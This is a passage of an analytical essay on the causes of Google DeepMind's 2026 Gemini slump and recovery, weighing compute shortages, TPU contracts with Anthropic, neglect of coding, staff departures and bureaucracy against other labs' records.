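DeepMind recovered with a model that used a great many chips. On 22 July, two weeks before the SemiAnalysis article, Pichai told investors that Gemini 4 was already in pre-training and that this was Google's most ambitious pre-training run so far. According to Zhang, he added that Google had put a large amount of compute and effort into it. If anything, this supports the view that a lab needs a lot of compute to lead.

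Google may have moved chips back to the flagship once it saw that Gemini was in trouble. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google usually responds to clear underperformance with a big reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". Any such chips could have come from Gemini 3.5 Pro, smaller projects in the lab, other Google businesses or new deliveries. Google has not published the source, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lab gained compute overall or only moved it around.

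The results also came too early to test the long contracts. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over DeepMind in August, says that each generation of Gemini takes at least a year of work. In November he said that his teams had chosen six or seven months earlier the directions that were now producing results, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). That would be around April or May, before his promotion and the SemiAnalysis forecast. DeepMind therefore did most of the work on Gemini 4 before Anthropic was due to receive the bulk of its TPUs. If the contracts do hurt the lab, the damage is more likely to appear in the models it trains in 2027.

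Kavukcuoglu credits much of the recovery to recursive self-improvement. AI agents now control part of the compute for Gemini's development and use it to run experiments by themselves, and he expects their share to grow. He gave no figures, and as head of the lab he has an interest in crediting its success to its methods. But if he is right, chips have become more valuable to DeepMind, because agents can use them to test ideas that its researchers never had time for.

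AI can also help labs get more computing out of the chips they have, though the published gains are small so far. Google's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to search for better algorithms. According to Google figures cited by DeepTech深科技, it found a scheduling method that frees about 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide and a faster calculation that cut Gemini's training time by about 1 per cent. These savings are worth a lot of money to Google, but they are far smaller than the fifth of TPU shipments that SemiAnalysis expects Anthropic to buy.

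### What went wrong in the first half of 2026

The slump was real, whatever caused it. Arthur Douillard, a DeepMind researcher, accepted that some of the problems described in the SemiAnalysis article had existed, and said his team had printed the article and kept it on their desks for motivation.

Three DeepMind engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed the delays on the lab's failure to prioritize coding. One of them dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. An employee who worked on training models gave much the same account in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Google delayed its flagship model by two months after internal tests showed it lagging in areas such as coding.

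Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google is not losing the AI race* that Pichai conceded the weakness in coding on the July earnings call but denied that Google had lost the frontier. He and the engineers had different reasons to talk about the delay, so their agreement is some evidence that the weakness in coding was real. The recovery is also consistent with their account. Carbon ranked second on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, an area where Google had historically done badly, and Neon was about level with Anthropic's best models.

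A shortage of chips may have contributed to DeepMind's neglect of coding. Zhang writes that limited compute and disagreements among project leaders left coding with relatively few resources. With more chips, DeepMind might have been able to pursue coding alongside its other work. But Anthropic, which had about a quarter less compute than DeepMind at the end of 2025, put a large part of its effort into coding. DeepMind could have done the same, so although the shortage forced its leaders to choose between projects, giving coding a low priority was their judgement.

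Kavukcuoglu has said the team was concentrating on Flash models at the time because it could improve them quickly. Small models also need fewer chips to serve, which would appeal to a company short of them, though he did not give that as a reason. He also said the gap between Google's internal and public models had been large before Argon. Some of the slump may therefore have come from a delay in releasing good models rather than a failure to build them.

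Kan and colleagues also blamed departures, especially from the teams working on reinforcement learning. Zeki Data, a British company, found that DeepMind was losing ground in the competition for talent while OpenAI and Anthropic gained (Fortune, 2026). But the best-known researchers to leave, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, left too late to have caused the slump. They announced their exits in June, when Gemini 3.5 Pro was already due.

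Staff who spoke to Nolan said people left partly out of frustration at being behind, so the slump may have caused some of the departures. They also cited aggressive recruiting by rivals and the hope of getting shares in a lab before it went public.

Gemini 4 did well after those researchers left and Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals followed them in August. This does not prove that Google could spare them, because they worked there for much of the year in which DeepMind was developing the model. The harm from losing them, like the harm from the TPU contracts, may appear only in later models.

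Slow decisions are the other common explanation. Kan and colleagues thought no new team could overcome Google's bureaucracy and timidity. They noted that Google had hired people from the coding start-up Windsurf in July 2025 and had gained little from it a year later. If so, Google knew coding was important by the summer of 2025 but was slow to act, which is a different failing from the one the engineers described.

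But Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn, so it can't have been hopelessly slow in August. Either the culture was less of an obstacle than SemiAnalysis thought, or it had started to change earlier, perhaps around April, when co-founder Sergey Brin urged hundreds of employees at a meeting to move faster. Kavukcuoglu denies that Google ever hesitated about competing at the frontier, according to 鲍. Google also disputes that low morale has hurt its models, The Next Web (2026) reported.

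### A lab with unused chips and labs with few

Elon Musk's lab xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 620,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 40 per cent of DeepMind's total. It struggled to use even those, because its first data centre had mismatched hardware and it was short of staff. Yet in August 2026 Micah Hill-Smith, the head of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that xAI's best model ranked above Google's.

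By November, however, Musk was telling his staff that they had fallen behind. A lab's total compute only sets an upper limit on what its researchers can use, and xAI's researchers seem to have been using much less than that. In August, Google was behind xAI despite having two and a half times as many chips. A shortage of compute at Google is a hard explanation to support unless very few of DeepMind's chips were going to its flagship model.

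Chinese labs come close to the frontier, very probably with less compute because of American export controls, though no reliable count of their chips is public. In October, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Carbon by 69 points on the test of knowledge work, but it did not lead the overall index.

Many of a leading lab's experiments fail. A lab that follows others already knows which approaches work, so it can save compute by skipping some of those failures. To get ahead, it would have to run more failed experiments of its own, so a shortage of chips may matter more to a lab trying to lead than to one content to stay a few months behind.

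Compute seems to help explain which labs can compete for the lead. Of the five Western labs that Epoch AI tracks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had the most compute at the end of 2025, and the same three had the best models in November 2026. With only five labs, the top three would match by chance one time in ten. Success also brings in money to buy chips, so it partly explains why the leading labs have more compute.

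Differences in compute do not easily explain the order within the leading group. Anthropic had the fewest chips of the three but was ahead of Google on the index in November. Google also fell from first place to about eighth and returned to first within a year, which is hard to explain by DeepMind's share of compute unless that share changed just as sharply.

### Figures that would separate the causes

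Outsiders don't know how much compute each lab had for research and training, which they would also need to know to judge whether Google Cloud won. They would need figures for every quarter since early 2025, broken down by project. They could then compare each model's score with the compute its lab had while developing it, which for Gemini means over at least the year before release. The scores would all have to come from one version of the index, and would ideally cover models that the labs had finished but not released.

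Suppose DeepMind had 100 units of research compute in autumn 2025. If the total fell to 60 in early 2026 and then rose to 150 for Gemini 4, a shortage would be a good explanation of the slump. If the total stayed near 100 while the amount used for coding rose from 5 units to 25, the engineers who blamed the lab's priorities would be right. If neither figure changed much, the cause would have to be people, methods or the timing of releases.

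Records of refused requests would help when both explanations are partly true. If the coding team asked for 25 units in 2025 and the lab refused because its chips were in use elsewhere, the shortage was partly to blame. The shortage was not to blame if the team never asked or the lab had chips to spare.

The same figures for 2027 would be a fairer test of the argument about long contracts than Gemini 4, because by then Anthropic should have many more of the TPUs Google promised it. If DeepMind's research compute grows more slowly than its rivals' and Gemini falls behind again, even with ample compute for coding, Kan and colleagues will have been right about the danger of selling so many chips, though wrong about the date and the odds.
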